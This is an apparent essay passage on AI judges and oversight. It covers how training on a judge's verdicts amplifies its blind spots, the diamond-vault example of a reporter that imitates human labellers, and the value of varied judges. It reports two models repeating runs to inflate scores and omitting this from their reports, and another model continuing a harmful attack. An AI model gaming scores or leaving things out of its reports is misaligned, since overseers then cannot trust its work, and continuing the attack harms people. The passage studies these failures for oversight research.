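The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This matters because many training methods use only comparisons. But training requires choosing between two attempts at one project, which is much harder than ranking models by their average over many projects. A correct ranking also doesn't help someone decide whether a piece of work is good enough to use.

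One reply to this premise is that people can judge more with help. They can ask another model to point out flaws, have two models debate, or use a proof checker or test suite where possible. But the premise is about independent checks, and a reviewer who relies on a model's explanation of why its answer is safe will miss whatever the explanation leaves out. A tool avoids this problem if it points to something the reviewer can confirm alone, such as a line in a table of drug interactions.

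### How training enlarges a judge's blind spot

A small flaw in a judge matters little if its verdicts are used once, to filter some answers. Training uses them repeatedly. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are fluent, reassuring and wrong, and the judge approves all of them. The other 98% are correct, and the judge approves 90% of these, because some correct replies sound hesitant. In each round the developer trains the model on the approved replies, and the model then produces replies in the proportions it was trained on. The odds of a reassuring wrong reply grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per round:

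odds after n rounds = (0.02 / 0.98) · (1 / 0.9)ⁿ

After 10 rounds, 5.5% of replies are of the wrong kind, rising to 22% after 25 rounds and 80% after 50. Someone who tested the judge before training would have found that about 98% of the replies it approved were correct. That measurement was accurate, but training then changed the mix of replies it was based on.

The process described in the fourth premise also strengthens good behaviour wherever the judge prefers it, so the premise doesn't favour either side by itself. If the judge had approved only 80% of the reassuring replies and 90% of the correct ones, the reassuring replies would have disappeared at about the same speed. But the premise does imply that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to the result of training on its verdicts. The result depends on which kinds of answer the judge slightly overrates, and a kind that is rare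 at first contributes almost nothing to the average.

Stopping early and the other remedies for repeated training can limit the damage. Mistakes also have to be common enough to come up in training, since a model that never writes the reassuring reply can't be rewarded for it. But a more capable model can produce a wider range of answers, including ones that exploit a flaw no weaker model would have found.

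### What is true and what evaluators would approve of

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem behind the fifth premise. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, so that everything looks fine to the people watching. The AI may well represent the theft internally, because it predicts the video by predicting events in the vault. The owners would like to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

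The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well in those cases. One translates what the model represents about the diamond. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two reporters give different answers only when the video misleads people, which is when the owners need the reporter.

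Greater competence makes it feasible for a reporter to imitate human labellers instead of telling the truth. Suppose pharmacists label 1,000 drug questions and get 30 wrong. A reporter that always tells the truth matches 970 of the labels. A weak model may predict pharmacists poorly, so a reporter that imitates their conclusions might match only 900, and training would favour the truthful one. A stronger model might predict them well enough to match 990. Training would then favour the imitator, and its higher score would look like progress.

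Coherence can't settle the matter, because a competent pharmacist's beliefs are coherent too.

Self-supervised methods have an advantage here because, if no human labels enter the training, nothing directly rewards the model for reproducing the pharmacists' 30 mistakes. But human approval can still influence the result in other ways. The search for coherent labels may settle on whichever concept is more salient, and developers who try several methods will tend to keep the one whose answers look best to them. Instruction-tuned models have also usually been trained on human preferences before they judge anything.

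The main objection to this premise is that it describes only a possibility. Telling the truth may be simpler for a network to learn, since it already represents the facts and would need extra machinery to simulate a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising reporters for being complicated or slow, and described circumstances in which training could still produce the imitating reporter. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that nobody has a guarantee, but not which reporter ordinary training would produce.

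A test from 2026 at least makes the separation easier to believe. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time to discover a new training technique. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the reports they wrote for readers, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. In the end, the researchers had to check every result.

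Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. But the reasoning contained information that would have lowered a reader's opinion of the work, and most of it was missing from the report, so a person who judged the report alone would have rewarded the omission.

A model can also judge an action correctly and still act against that judgment. In simulated replays of a security incident, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 often carried on with an attack that it said, when asked separately, would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A developer who measured alignment by asking the model for its judgment would have missed this behaviour.

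### When better judging keeps pace

The most direct reply to the whole argument is that competence improves judging as well as producing. The number of errors that pass is a product:

errors made × share the model misses × share people miss

For the weak model this is 300 × ½ × ⅓ = 50, and for the strong one 50 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27. The example assumes that the strong model catches 40% of its own errors and the weak one 50%. If the strong model caught 80%, only 10 errors would reach people. They would catch one and miss nine, so the total harm would be 18 even if each error did double damage. People's checks would be as weak as before, but that would matter much less because fewer errors would reach them.

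Whether a more competent model's judgment deserves less trust depends heavily on whether the share of its own errors that it catches rises or falls as it improves, and the evidence is divided. When Gemma models were trained on their own verdicts about logic puzzles, the larger ones came closer to the results of training on correct answers, and the larger judges in the study by Goel and colleagues gave more weight to accuracy. The work on self-preference found no comparable improvement. The studies also rarely measure how many of its own remaining errors a model can find. They mostly measure how often it judges a standard set of answers correctly, and that score can rise even as the model gets worse at finding its own errors.

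### When checking is easier than doing

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave another reply in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people and models can supervise work somewhat beyond what they could do themselves. The argument is strongest where there is an external verifier, such as a proof checker, which has none of the model's misconceptions.

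The freelance projects are an ordinary counterexample, since judging a 3D model took much the same skills as making one. Medical advice probably falls in between. Checking whether an answer mentions the risk of bleeding is much easier than writing the answer, but checking that it leaves out nothing important requires knowing everything that might be relevant. Omissions therefore tend to be hard to catch, and a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge as the producer will miss the same things.

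### When the judges differ

Developers can also use several judges and investigate an answer if any of them objects. Suppose each of three judges misses 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss an error only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But suppose that 30% of errors are ones that no judge can see, and that each judge misses a seventh of the rest, so that each still misses 40% overall. The three together then miss

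0.30 + 0.70 · (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302

or about 30%. Adding a hundred more judges of the same sort would not bring it below 30%, and every extra judge would add false alarms. Variety among the judges is worth much more than their number.

Goel and colleagues also have some evidence that differences between models help in training. In their weak-to-strong experiment, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to their supervisors' before training. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain). On questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Some of that is presumably chance, because two training runs of the same model will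 differ on some questions. The rest suggests that a weaker model can pass on knowledge that the stronger one lacks.

A somewhat weaker model that learned from different data may be a more useful judge than the best available model, if it can detect errors that the producer can't. For a developer who has only one judge, Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest asking it to compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. This makes the judge fairer to answers it didn't write, but doesn't give it any knowledge it lacked.

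Finding a judge with different blind spots is difficult. Without an answer key, a developer can still see how often two models agree, but the similarity measure also needs each model's accuracy, which can't be calculated without correct answers. A developer could establish that two models fail in different places on questions people can answer, but if the models mostly agree on questions nobody can answer yet, that could mean that both are right or that both have made the same mistake.
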